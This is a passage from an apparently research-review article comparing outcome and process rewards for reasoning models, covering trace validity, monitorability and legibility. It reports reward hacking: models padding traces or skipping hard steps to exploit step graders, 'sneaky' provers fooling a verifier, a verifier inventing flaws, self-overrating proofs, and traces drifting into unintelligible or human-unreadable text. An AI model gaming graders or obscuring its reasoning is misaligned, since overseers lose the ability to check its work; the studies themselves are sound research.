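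Outcome training can also make a hint's influence easier to detect. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) followed two models that already wrote long traces and measured how well another model could tell from a trace whether a hint had influenced the answer. Detection usually improved over the first 300 training steps, then levelled off or declined. It improved most when the training included tasks that test whether a model follows instructions exactly.

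This improvement doesn't seem to come from a closer link between trace and answer. At the checkpoints where detection worked best, the models tended to attend more to the prompt and, while answering, less to the trace. Attention is only indirect evidence of dependence, though. When Xiong and colleagues altered the conclusion at the end of a trace, the answers of the Qwen3-4B checkpoints with the best detection scores also generally followed the trace most faithfully. In the other model, which has 1.5 billion parameters and was distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the two measures agreed on competition mathematics but much less consistently elsewhere.

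## Comparing outcome rewards with rewards for the steps themselves

Some researchers isolate the effect of the reward by training copies of the same model on the same problems and changing only the reward. If the copy rewarded for right answers writes worse steps than the copy rewarded for good steps, the reward is the likely cause, unless the second copy also had outside help.

### Human graders and grade-school problems

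*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) is an early comparison that predates GRPO. The researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K in two ways. In the outcome version, the model got five worked examples in its prompt and wrote 96 solutions to each training problem. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the solutions with correct final answers, then repeated the cycle. In the process version, they trained the model to imitate the human-written solutions that come with GSM8K.

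At test time, each model again wrote 96 solutions per problem, and a majority vote or a reward model picked one to submit. For each model, people then checked 200 solutions with correct final answers. The trace error is the share of these with at least one wrong step. In the table, the lower figure in brackets counts only errors both raters found, and the upper figure counts errors either rater found.

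| Training | Solution chosen by | Wrong answers (%) | Trace error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 (7.9–31.7) |
| Imitation | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 (4.8–18.0) |
| Imitation, then outcome reward | Majority vote | 20.2 | 12.1 (4.6–19.6) |
| Outcome reward | Outcome-trained reward model | 16.6 | 12.4 (2.1–22.8) |
| Imitation | Outcome-trained reward model | 14.8 | 4.4 (0.6–8.3) |
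| Imitation | Step-trained reward model | 14.1 | 3.5 (0.5–6.5) |

The first two models were about equally accurate, but the outcome-trained one had far more faulty steps behind its right answers, however the errors are counted. In one example, the model has to work out how many face masks Tyrion uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. It correctly finds that he uses six masks a day, then writes that there are "2 days in a day" and multiplies by 2, which gives the right total.

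This gap can't all be due to the reward, because the imitating model had seen thousands of good solutions and the other had seen five. The third row, where the imitating model was trained further on final answers, is a better test. The model then gave fewer wrong answers, but the outcome reward had no measurable effect on the steps it had learned to write. Its trace error went from 11.4 to 12.1 percent, which is not a significant change.

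### How a grader trained on outcomes learned to check steps

The reward models in the table are language models that predict, after each step, whether the solution is on track. The researchers trained one only on outcomes, labelling every step of a solution "correct" if the final answer was right and "incorrect" otherwise. They trained the other on 1,560 solutions in which people had marked the first major mistake. Surprisingly, the outcome-trained model agreed with the human step labels more often (85 percent of the time) than with outcome labels like those it was trained on (77 percent).

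Timing may be part of the reason. If a solution first goes wrong at step five, the outcome label for step one is "incorrect", but a model that has read only step one has no information about the later error. Its reasonable prediction is "correct", which matches the human label. Timing can't be the whole explanation, since Uesato and colleagues report similar results for the final step alone. They suspect that it is easier for the model to recognize a sound step than to work out the answer internally and compare it with the solution's.

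Choosing solutions with the outcome-trained reward model cut the imitating model's trace error from 11.4 to 4.4 percent, close to the 3.5 percent achieved with human step labels. Trace error counts reasoning mistakes only in solutions with correct answers, so the reward model's scores must have depended on something in the steps. The reward model learned from outcomes alone, but its score is not an outcome reward, because two solutions with the same answer can get different scores.

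The researchers also used the reward model during training. When they fine-tuned the five-example model on the solutions the reward model scored highest, rather than on solutions with right answers, the trace error fell from 12.4 to 5.5 percent. This improvement is uncertain, because counting only errors that both raters found gives 2.1 and 2.6 percent, or about four and five solutions in 200.

Uesato and colleagues warn that these findings may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to the right answer, so the outcome is good evidence of whether the steps are correct. On multiple-choice questions, where guesses often succeed, a reward model trained on outcomes would learn much less about the steps.

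### Five rewards for one small model

In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul also used GSM8K, but they trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model less than a hundredth of the size, with GRPO. Their process reward is the share of the model's steps that match a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for traces more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. They trained one copy on this reward, one on an outcome reward and three on mixtures of the two. They measured accuracy on all 1,319 test problems but examined the traces on only 45, divided equally among easy, medium and hard problems.

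| Reward | Accuracy (%) | Valid traces | Difference from reference length (steps) | Share of steps matching the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 33.1 | 0.56 | 3.00 | 0.79 |
| Outcome only | 53.8 | 0.40 | 3.64 | 0.77 |
| Process only | 63.7 | 0.22 | 6.49 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 process, 0.1 outcome | 61.1 | 0.60 | 3.49 | 0.84 |

The abstract states that process-only training gave more valid steps than outcome-only training, and lengths closer to the reference. The table contradicts both claims. The process-only model was the most accurate, but it had the fewest valid traces, and their lengths were furthest from the reference. It also had the lowest share of matching steps, which its reward was meant to raise. GPT-4o, which the researchers used to classify errors, often found contradictions in the process-only model's long traces.

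The test used only 45 problems, so these comparisons are imprecise. The base model produced 25 valid traces and the outcome-only model 18, and a rough 95 percent interval for the difference runs from a fall of 36 percentage points to a rise of 5. The gap between the outcome-only and process-only models, 18 valid traces against 10, is also just within the range of chance. The gap between the process-only model and the mixture, 10 against 27, is too large to be explained by the choice of problems, but each figure comes from a single training run, and another run might have given a different result.

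The accuracy figures come from many more problems, but still from only one run each. The researchers measured the base model's 33.1 percent without letting it write any reasoning, so some of the apparent gain from every reward may come from writing steps. Of the other mixtures, the one with equal weights reached 57.4 percent. The one with a process weight of 0.1 reached 49.3 percent, which is lower than outcome-only training. If that difference isn't due to chance, adding a small process reward can reduce accuracy.

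### Unexplained jumps to the right answer

Harder problems give a model more incentive to cover a gap in its derivation. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines correct answers from Qwen3-4B after outcome-only training and sorts the flaws in their reasoning into six types. One type, the "miracle step", is a sudden jump to a correct result that nothing before it supports. In one trace, the model has to find all pairs of functions that satisfy an equation. It tries two pairs that fail, then writes down the correct pair without explaining where it came from. It checks this pair for n = 1 and declares it the only solution.

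To find out where such results come from, the researchers made the model answer immediately, without reasoning, and collected its 64 most likely answers. The right answer was on the list for 83 percent of problems where the model's trace had contained an unexplained jump, compared with 63 percent of problems where the trace had other flaws. The model could apparently reach many of these answers without the derivation, and an outcome reward is the same whether an answer is recalled or derived. Mang and colleagues think the model had memorized some of the answers before the reinforcement learning, though they acknowledge that the link is only a correlation.

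Their alternative is a rubric reward. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a ten-point marking scheme for each training problem, and a smaller model uses it to score each trace from 0 to 10. The scheme has to accept any sound method and deducts marks for gaps between steps. The researchers trained a second copy of Qwen3-4B with this score in place of the outcome reward and left everything else unchanged.

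On AIME 2024, the chance that at least one of 1,024 attempts had both a right answer and reasoning that Gemini approved rose from 26.7 percent with the outcome reward to 62.6 percent with the rubric reward. Much of this gain reflects more right answers, since the chance of at least one right answer, with or without approved reasoning, also rose from 57.9 to 83.9 percent. The measure that includes Gemini's approval has the same weakness as CoT-Pass@K at large K, and the exam has only 30 problems.

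Across the four test sets, unexplained jumps fell from 175 to 50. These counts exclude flawed traces that scored full marks on Gemini's rubric, on the grounds that the rubric reward could not have fixed them. But rubric training teaches a model to score full marks, so the exclusion probably removes more flawed traces from the rubric-trained model than from the other model.

Human review suggests a smaller improvement. Among solutions with correct answers on the four test sets, reviewers found flaws in 152 of 403 (38 percent) from the outcome-trained model and 153 of 457 (33 percent) from the rubric-trained model. The rubric-trained model therefore produced about a fifth more sound solutions and almost the same number of flawed solutions with correct answers. The kinds of flaw seem to have changed more than their number. In the Gemini-based counts, unexplained jumps and unchecked conditions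 became less common, while errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118.

### Penalizing flawed successes

Ding and colleagues found that their outcome-trained model kept reaching about 30 percent of its right answers through flawed reasoning. To correct this, they trained a 4-billion-parameter model to find the first error in a reasoning trace and used it to change the reward. A right answer earned 1 if the reasoning was sound and 0 if it was flawed, and a wrong answer earned −1.

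Because GRPO compares each response with its group, it can encourage a flawed success early in training and discourage the same one later. Suppose sound successes, flawed successes and wrong answers receive rewards of 1, 0 and −1. In a group of eight with one sound success, two flawed ones and five wrong answers, the mean reward is −0.5 and each flawed success has an advantage of about +0.71. Once the model improves to four sound successes, two flawed ones and two wrong answers, the mean is 0.25 and each flawed success has an advantage of about −0.30. The advantage becomes negative when sound successes outnumber wrong answers. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained with flawed successes treated as wrong from the start improved more slowly at first than one trained with the outcome reward, but ended up more accurate.

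The study compared the milder penalty with an outcome-only control on Qwen2.5-32B. Qwen3-32B judged the traces that reached correct answers, and people checked 20 of those traces from each trained model on each test.

| Test | Accuracy, outcome only → penalty (%) | Flawed share by model judge (%) | Flawed traces found by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.9 → 42.4 | 15.5 → 7.1 | 4 of 20 → 2 of 20 |
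| AIME 2025 | 29.5 → 33.5 | 10.9 → 1.7 | 1 of 20 → 0 of 20 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science, multiple choice) | 51.0 → 53.1 | 45.7 → 42.0 | 10 of 20 → 7 of 20 |

Accuracy and trace quality both improved, and responses did not get longer. However, the judge, Qwen3-32B, had also labelled the errors used to train the 4-billion-parameter detector, so its scores may favour traces that fit its own labels. In the human check, flawed traces also fell, from 15 in 60 to 9 in 60, but a difference that small could be due to chance. The penalty barely helped on the multiple-choice questions. A model can often guess the right answer to these, and the detector was trained only on mathematics.

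*Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) explains why outcome training tolerates flawed traces that reach the right answer. The average reward can rise by the same amount whether the model produces more valid traces or gets more right answers from flawed ones. The argument uses the same average reward as Wen and colleagues' theorem, but assumes that valid traces always reach the right answer. If half of a model's traces are valid and flawed ones succeed 20 percent of the time, the average reward is 0.6. The model can raise it to 0.7 by making 62.5 percent of its traces valid, or by keeping validity at 50 percent and raising the success rate of flawed traces to 40 percent.

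Ye and colleagues filter the responses used in training instead of changing the reward. They score the steps with a process reward model and discard responses that have right answers but low step scores. In a sample from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, about 26 percent of responses with right answers had flawed reasoning, according to Anthropic's Claude. Dropping the lower-scoring half of these responses removed 66 percent of the flawed ones and reduced the flawed share to about 18 percent. Dropping half at random would have removed 50 percent of the flawed ones, so the filter is useful but far from precise.

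### A comparison with checked traces

All these results except those of the DeepMind experiment rely partly on model judges. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, avoid them by training a 107-million-parameter model on artificial stories in which people pass objects around. A program compares each solution with the correct trace and answer, and counts it as a success only if both match. Some questions ask where an object ends up, while others, called abductive, ask the model to work backwards to a missing event.

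The study's usual reward gives 0.2 for a right answer and a further 0.8 if the trace also matches, with nothing for a wrong answer. In tests of different trace weights, rewarding only the outcome left the model worse at abductive questions than it had been before reinforcement learning. A trace weight of 0.2 was enough to recover the loss. Like the cave-maze model, this one had learned from valid traces before outcome training began, so outcome training could undo some of that learning. However, the test scores the trace and answer together, so the decline could come from either.

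### Rewarding the quality of proofs

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek later trained a model on proofs, which it had left out of R1-Zero's training. Mathematicians scored a set of proofs 1 if complete and rigorous, 0.5 if sound with minor gaps, or 0 if fatally flawed. A verifier model learned to predict these scores and list the problems it found. Its scores then served as the reward for a model that writes proofs.

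At first, the verifier could earn full reward for giving a bad proof a low score even if the flaws it listed did not exist. The researchers added a second grader to check whether the flaws were real. By that grader's scores, the average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the verifier's scoring of proofs. When the proof writer had to write and assess a proof in one go, it also tended to call the proof correct even where the verifier easily found errors. The researchers therefore made about a quarter of its reward depend on an honest self-assessment.

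The final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. It reached these results by generating and revising large pools of candidate proofs. Shao and colleagues state that models trained on final answers often write invalid proofs and accept flawed ones. But they did not train a matching model on final answers alone, and the models they used for comparison, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, differ from theirs in many other ways. The results show that rewarding proof quality can work at a large scale, but they don't show how much worse the same model would have done with an outcome reward.

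### How models exploit step rewards

A grader of reasoning steps is easier to fool than a program that checks a final number against the correct one, and reinforcement learning tends to exploit the grader's mistakes. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), concludes that step scores are often better than outcome scores for choosing among finished solutions, but that their advantage during reinforcement learning is much less clear.

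A model can exploit a step reward by leaving out difficult steps. Ding and colleagues tested a reward based on the share of correct steps before the first error. The model learned to write only the steps it was confident about. Its accuracy rose at first and then stalled, and its written reasoning developed the logical jumps that step rewards are supposed to prevent.

A model can also raise its average step score by padding. If four of a trace's five steps are right, the average is 0.8. Adding five correct restatements of the question raises it to 0.9 without fixing the wrong step. Ye and colleagues found that a reward blending step scores with the outcome encouraged such long, repetitive traces. Padding may also explain why the process-only model in *Reward Granularity in RLVR* wrote such long traces despite the length penalty.

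Graders can also reward fluency. Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a model asked for the maximum of (wx + xy + yz)/(w² + x² + y² + z²) for positive numbers. The model assumes all four are equal and gets 3/4, but the true maximum is (1 + √5)/4, about 0.81. Because the solution is tidy and applies plausible inequalities, the process reward model scored it 0.736, above the 0.643 average for wrong solutions to the same problem. The researchers subtract that average from the score of each wrong solution, which leaves this one a bonus of only 0.093. Accuracy on the MATH-500 test was 74.9 percent with their method and 69.7 percent with an outcome reward, but they did not measure whether the steps became more valid.

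Liu and colleagues explain that the training labels for a process reward model can record either whether each step is correct or how likely it is to lead to the right answer. Some models are trained on the second kind of label, and they will give a high score to a false step that usually leads to the right answer. They assign credit more precisely than an outcome reward does, but they don't measure whether the steps are valid either.

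Rubric training also lengthened responses, but the extra length isn't always padding. Mang and colleagues show why longer responses can contain more visible errors even when the reasoning is better. One problem gives the position of a point after six rounds of the same reflections and shift, and asks where it started. The outcome-trained model mixes up single moves with whole rounds and undoes only two rounds. Its answer is still right because every second round returns the point to its starting place. The rubric-trained model identifies and proves this pattern and solves the problem properly, but makes a slip while checking its work. A strict grader marks both traces as flawed, although only the first would mislead a student.

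### What the comparisons say about outcome rewards

In most of these experiments, the model with a step reward wrote better traces than the one with an outcome reward, but the outcome reward didn't necessarily make the steps worse. Where the researchers also know how good the model's traces were before this training, the outcome reward mostly seems to have had little effect on them. Trace error hardly changed in Uesato and colleagues' imitation-trained model, and the share of flawed traces stayed flat in Ding and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model. Wen and colleagues saw the share of approved traces rise. Traces did get worse on the abductive questions and possibly in the small GSM8K model, though the decline in that model could be due to chance.

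The comparisons also suggest that models can become accurate without being rewarded for correct answers reached through flawed reasoning. The rubric reward and the penalty both raised accuracy, and Yu and colleagues' added rewards for sufficiency and causal importance left it about the same. At least in mathematics, rewarding flawed reasoning that reaches the correct answer seems to hinder later learning.

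It is harder to say how much outcome rewards hold learning back, because the step rewards included information about how to solve the problems that the outcome-trained copies never received. This information came from Gemini's marking schemes, Qwen3-32B's error labels and GSM8K's reference calculations. A fairer test would give both copies the same information before training them with different rewards.

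Uesato and colleagues came closest to making this comparison. They took a model trained to imitate human solutions, then trained one copy on final answers and another with a reward model built from human step labels. When a reward model chose which solutions to submit, the trace error rate was 3.7 percent for the final-answer copy and 3.8 percent for the step-reward copy. The step-reward copy gave slightly fewer wrong answers, 12.9 percent against 14.2. On grade-school problems, an outcome reward led to no more trace errors than a step reward when the model had first learned from human solutions and a reward model chose among its outputs.

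## Experiments on whether outside readers can follow the traces

The step rewards in these comparisons were meant to make reasoning more valid, but valid reasoning can still be hard for others to follow. Researchers test legibility by giving traces to people or other models and measuring how well they can check, continue or use them.

### People checking solutions under time pressure

In the best-known experiment, from 2024, Kirchner and colleagues lightly fine-tuned a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on mathematical text, including human-written proofs and derivations. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on grade-school word problems, rewarding only correct final answers and applying a small penalty for moving away from the starting model.

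Accuracy rose and the solutions became longer, because the model began to solve each problem in several ways. Later in training, the text was largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right.

To measure the effect on readers, the researchers recruited 75 people to judge solutions from the starting model and from the model after 3,000 and 7,000 training steps. Each person saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions and had 45 seconds for each, with no calculator or scratch paper. The researchers told them to overlook awkward language and concentrate on the mathematics. The study collected 15,983 judgements, including those for the remedy described below.

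People could reliably tell right solutions from wrong ones when the starting model had written them. They were slower and less accurate with the trained model's solutions. They made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimized solutions, according to OpenAI's summary of the study, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not reliably solve, where a reader most needs to catch mistakes.

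Readers may have made some of these errors because they ran out of time. A solution that works through the problem three times takes longer to read, and readers given ten minutes might have done much better. The scoring could also have exaggerated the decline. The study defines a correct solution as one with the right final answer, so a reader who rejected such a solution because of a false step would apparently have been marked wrong. If training produced more right answers with flawed reasoning, careful readers would have scored worse.

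The choice of problems also matters, because the researchers left out those on which all 128 sampled solutions were right or all were wrong. As a model improves, the problems it still sometimes gets wrong tend to be harder, and their solutions harder to check. None of this explains why the late solutions became unintelligible, but it makes the size of the effect on human readers less certain.

### The accuracy cost of checkable solutions

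Kirchner and colleagues then tried to keep the solutions readable by training the large model, the prover, against a much smaller one, the verifier. The verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. Training alternated between two phases:

1. The verifier learned to score right solutions above wrong ones, using solutions from the starting model and from earlier rounds.
2. The prover wrote solutions in one of two roles. In the "helpful" role it earned reward for right solutions that the verifier scored highly. In the "sneaky" role it earned reward for wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly.

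The sneaky solutions from each round went into the verifier's next training set, so a trick that had worked once was less likely to work again. By the last round, people could check the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as the starting model's. The prover had also become much better at the problems, but its accuracy rose only about half as much as under training that rewarded right answers alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax.

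Part of the loss in accuracy may come from the reward design. In the version that worked best, any solution with a below-average verifier score received a reward of −1, even if a helpful prover had reached the right answer. This discouraged methods that were correct but unconvincing to a weak model.

Kirchner and colleagues also accept that their estimate may be too pessimistic, because they required the same text to serve as both the model's working and its explanation. They suggest letting one model reason freely and training another to rewrite the result. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* develops this idea with a "translator" model that turns a fixed solver's solutions into a checkable form. This approach could preserve accuracy for someone who only wants to check an answer, but it would be less useful for monitoring, because the rewritten solution might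 not show how the solver reached its answer.

### Rewarding traces that other models can continue

*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces REMUL, a newer method that uses other models as readers during training. A "speaker" model writes a trace and an answer. The training program cuts the trace after 25, 50 and 75 percent of its lines and gives each shortened trace, with the question, to three "listener" models. Each listener continues the reasoning to an answer. The speaker earns one point for each listener answer that matches its own, up to nine.

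This reward does not depend on whether the answer is right. To recover accuracy, the researchers then fine-tuned the speaker on correct answers, computing the training error on the answer tokens but not the trace. They also trained separate copies with a reward for right answers alone, listener agreement alone, or the sum of the two.

They then measured the legibility of Qwen3-14B's traces on four reasoning benchmarks. Another model, GPT-OSS-20B, rated the traces using the scale and prompt from Emmons and colleagues. These are the averages over the four benchmarks.

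| Training | Accuracy (%) | Legibility score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3 | 93.2 |
| Right answers only | 54.0 | 91.1 |
| Listener agreement only | 48.1 | 94.7 |
| Both rewards added together | 49.8 | 93.2 |
| REMUL (listener agreement, then answer fine-tuning) | 53.0 | 94.1 |

Rewarding only right answers lowered legibility by 2.1 points, while rewarding only listener agreement raised it by 1.5. The drop appeared on all four benchmarks, ranging from 1.7 to 2.5 points, so it probably does not depend on the choice of questions. But all four scores come from the same trained model, and another training run might give a different result.

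The change is also small. Emmons and colleagues' scale runs from 0 to 4, so the scores in the table are presumably percentages of the maximum, and 2.1 points would be less than 0.1 on the original scale. The starting model already scored near the top of the scale, and its traces after outcome training were still much easier to follow than the unintelligible text in the 2024 experiment. Sivakumaran and colleagues trained on only 1,250 questions, three times each, so their result is little evidence of what much longer training would do.

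A speaker could exploit the listener reward by stating its answer in the first few lines. Other tests suggest that this was not the main effect. The researchers forced the model to answer from partial traces and measured how much of the trace it needed to answer correctly. After REMUL training, it needed more of the trace on three benchmarks and slightly less on the fourth. After training on right answers alone, it needed less on all four, a sign that the trace had lower causal importance.

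REMUL sacrificed much less accuracy than the prover-verifier game did. Its final accuracy was 1 point below that of answer-only training and almost 2 points above the starting model's. Adding the two rewards together was much less successful, perhaps because they conflicted when applied to the same trace.

### Guessing the answer from part of a trace

Sullivan and Koller, whose theorems allow unlimited language drift under outcome rewards, also looked for drift in practice. They trained three small base models on GSM8K, separately with RLVR and with SFT on worked solutions, using five random seeds for each combination, for a total of 30 runs.

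Each trained model's traces were cut into prefixes containing 0 to 90 percent of the text, in steps of 10 percentage points. Three small instruction-tuned models then read each prefix, without the question, and guessed the final answer. A guess counted as right if it matched the trained model's answer, even if that answer was wrong.

A model's traces count as legible if readers can often guess its answers early. In one example, Sarah buys three notebooks at $4 each and two pens at $2 each. Once the trace shows $12 for the notebooks and $4 for the pens, a reader can guess that the answer will be 16.

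Sullivan and Koller plotted the readers' success against prefix length and calculated the area between the RLVR and SFT curves. A negative area means the RLVR traces were less legible.

| Model | Accuracy after RLVR (%) | Accuracy after SFT (%) | Legibility, RLVR minus SFT | The same at matched accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23 | 32 | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 12 | 24 | −0.17 | −0.18 |
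| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 79 | 63 | +0.02 | +0.01 |

The last column compares checkpoints with similar accuracy, so lower accuracy cannot be the only reason the RLVR traces of Llama and Gemma were harder to follow.

Sullivan and Koller do not give the unit of the area. If each tenth of the trace counts as one unit of width, −0.24 means that readers guessed the answer about 3 percentage points less often on average. If the whole trace counts as roughly one unit, the gap is about 27 points. The smaller figure is more plausible. In a related test the area for Qwen was 0.56, which would be an average gap of about 62 points if the whole trace were roughly one unit. An average gap that large is unlikely because readers can guess almost nothing from the early prefixes.

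The less legible traces were still useful to the models that wrote them. When Sullivan and Koller replaced a model's trace with one of similar length for another question, the model's original answer became much less probable, in both the RLVR and SFT models.

### New tasks or an unfamiliar style

Sullivan and Koller think the difference between the models supports their hypothesis that drift arises mainly on novel tasks. Before training, all three models went on to write and answer further questions after answering the first, and the program graded the last answer it found. Qwen's last answer was right 20 percent of the time, but its first answer was right in a further 41 percent of cases. About two thirds of its improvement to 79 percent could therefore come from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma rarely got either the first or the last answer right, so they had to learn more of the method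 during training.

The RLVR traces could also have scored lower without RLVR making anything less readable, if SFT made the other traces unusually easy for these readers. SFT directly teaches the plain textbook style of GSM8K's worked solutions, and instruction-tuned models have probably been trained on a lot of similar text. Qwen may have written in much the same style from the start, which would leave little difference between its two versions. The experiment can't rule this out, because it compares RLVR with SFT and does not measure the legibility of the base models' traces.

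The example traces fit either explanation. One problem asks how many DVDs Billy sells if three customers buy one each, two buy two each and three buy none. Llama's SFT trace begins with the multiplication for the first three customers. Its RLVR trace begins by restating the number of customers and takes longer to reach the same sum. A person would find the RLVR trace wordy but clear. But its first third gives less information about the answer than the first third of the SFT trace, so the test would score it as less legible.

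The test can also miss real changes in meaning. In another problem, grooming a dog costs $100 before a 30 percent discount, but Llama's RLVR trace calls the $100 the cost of the dog. Sullivan and Koller give this as an example of drift, since the words no longer refer to the right thing. But the readers never see the question, so they can't notice the mistake and can still easily work out that the answer will be 70.

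In a further test, each run's traces were read by the other four runs of the same model and training method. For Llama and Gemma, the RLVR runs were worse at reading one another's traces than the SFT runs were. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each RLVR run had drifted in its own direction. That may be so, but the SFT runs would be expected to read one another's traces well because they had all imitated the same solutions. Qwen's RLVR runs read one another's traces better than its SFT runs did.

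The evidence for the role of novelty is also weak. Only one of the three models could already solve the problems, and it also differed from the others in family and size. Gemma showed a smaller legibility gap than Llama, even though the task was harder for Gemma. Sullivan and Koller suggest that Gemma succeeded too rarely for training to change it much. This explanation is reasonable, but it implies that drift should be greatest on tasks of intermediate difficulty for the model.

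Kirchner and colleagues' 2024 experiment counts against the strongest version of the hypothesis, because their model's solutions became unintelligible even though it was already fairly good at grade-school problems and had seen some of the GSM8K training data. It also counts against SFT explaining the whole effect, because the model had learned from human-written derivations and then moved away from them. A cleaner test would fine-tune one base model on worked solutions, continue with RLVR on problems of varying novelty, and measure legibility throughout.

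### How much traces from released models help weaker ones

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, study models as released. They collected 84,396 traces from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic questions. Two much weaker models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, received longer and longer pieces of each successful trace and tried to finish the problem. Without a trace, these models solved only about a fifth of the mathematics problems.

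The main measure, first-order transfer utility, is the weak models' accuracy averaged over the length of the trace. If they solve 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent of problems after successive quarters, the score is 50 percent. A second measure is how evenly the points at which they first succeed are spread through the traces, from zero if all the points fall in the same place to 100 percent if they are evenly spread. Roytburg and colleagues also measured the traces' length, repetition and backtracking.

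The table shows the ranks of seven of the 12 models, with 1 as the best. For length, the shortest traces rank highest.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Length | Transfer utility | Evenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81 | 4 | 11 | 5 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70 | 10 | 1 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70 | 11 | 3 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill (32B) | 68 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Magistral-Small | 62 | 2 | 12 | 3 |
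| OpenReasoning-32B | 58 | 12 | 2 | 12 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49 | 1 | 7 | 2 |

Across models and datasets, higher accuracy went with somewhat lower transfer utility (a rank correlation of −0.39). Roytburg and colleagues state that the most accurate and the most concise models rank lowest for transfer utility, but the full ranking is more mixed. The two most accurate models came 11th and 9th, while the next two most accurate, Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, came first and third. Gemma-3-12B, which wrote the shortest traces, came seventh.

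Longer traces helped the weak models more (correlation 0.68). This is partly because a long trace can spell out steps that a concise one omits, but a trace can also help by revealing the answer. When Roytburg and colleagues removed every piece in which the answer had already appeared, Kimi-K2-Thinking fell from first to sixth in mathematics and from second to ninth in science. Most other models' rankings changed much less, and OpenReasoning-32B ranked first on all three datasets.

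Traces with high transfer utility were also easier for weak models to check, at least in mathematics. When Roytburg and colleagues planted errors in correct traces, Phi-3-Mini caught 88 percent of these traces from Kimi-K2-Thinking and 77 percent from GPT-OSS-120B. When the mistakes were the models' own, it caught 73 percent and 35 percent, respectively. On the science questions, its judgements were only slightly better than chance whichever model had written the trace. A reader who doesn't know the relevant facts may be unable to tell whether the reasoning is right, even if they can follow it.

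Roytburg and colleagues suggest that current training methods favour traces that work for strong models but that weaker ones learn little from. Their ranking can't establish this, because it compares released models and includes no traces from before outcome training, and they caution that their results are correlations. Even closely related models are hard to compare. DeepSeek-R1-Distill learned by imitating R1's traces, yet it ranks seven places below R1. That could be due to its smaller size, its different base model or what it failed to learn from R1.

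### People and models as readers

Of these four studies, only Kirchner and colleagues' includes human readers. It found that training a model to write solutions a small verifier could check also made them easier for people to check, which is some reason to use models as substitutes for human readers.

The substitution did not always work. With a verifier ten times smaller than usual, the prover filled its solutions with repeated promises to define useful concepts and then got the sums wrong. Another variant rewarded the prover for a high verifier score even when the solution was wrong. The verifier became harder to fool over successive rounds, but people did not become significantly better at judging the solutions. The result for people comes from a pilot with only ten participants, who saw the rounds in order and may have improved with practice or become tired.

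A weak model can use thousands of tokens of explicit working, which helps explain why verbose models scored well on transfer utility, but a person with 45 seconds can't read that much. The same training could therefore make traces more useful to a monitoring model while making them harder for a user to check.

Models can also understand text that people can't read. Sullivan and Koller cite work by Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026), who prompted models to compress text into a form that people can't read but other models can, without much loss. A reward based on listener agreement might not discourage such text if all the listeners could read it.

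## Switching between languages within a trace

A trace also becomes hard to follow when part of it is in a language the reader doesn't know. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known example of a model that mixes languages in its traces. DeepSeek trained it by applying GRPO to the pretrained model DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first fine-tuning on worked solutions. All the training questions were in Chinese or English. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent over 10,400 updates of 512 responses each.

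*DeepSeek-R1* reports that the answers improved, but the traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek suspects the mixing came from the base model's training data, which was mostly in those two languages. The outcome reward did not penalize switching languages.

### How DeepSeek kept R1 to one language

For R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on several thousand example traces. The supplement to the paper's *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), describes how the company made them. R1-Zero wrote several traces for each problem, and DeepSeek kept those with right answers and a readable format. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, then polished the reasoning and translated it into the language of the question. The examples also made R1 write "I" more often, whereas R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid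 the first person. DeepSeek warns that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

DeepSeek also added a language-consistency reward during reinforcement learning:

language-consistency reward = words in the target language / all words in the trace

A 200-word Chinese trace with 10 English words gets a reward of 0.95 for language consistency. A correct answer adds 1, for a total of 1.95, leaving aside the reward for correct formatting. A wrong answer reached entirely in Chinese gets 1, so being right still matters more than keeping to one language.

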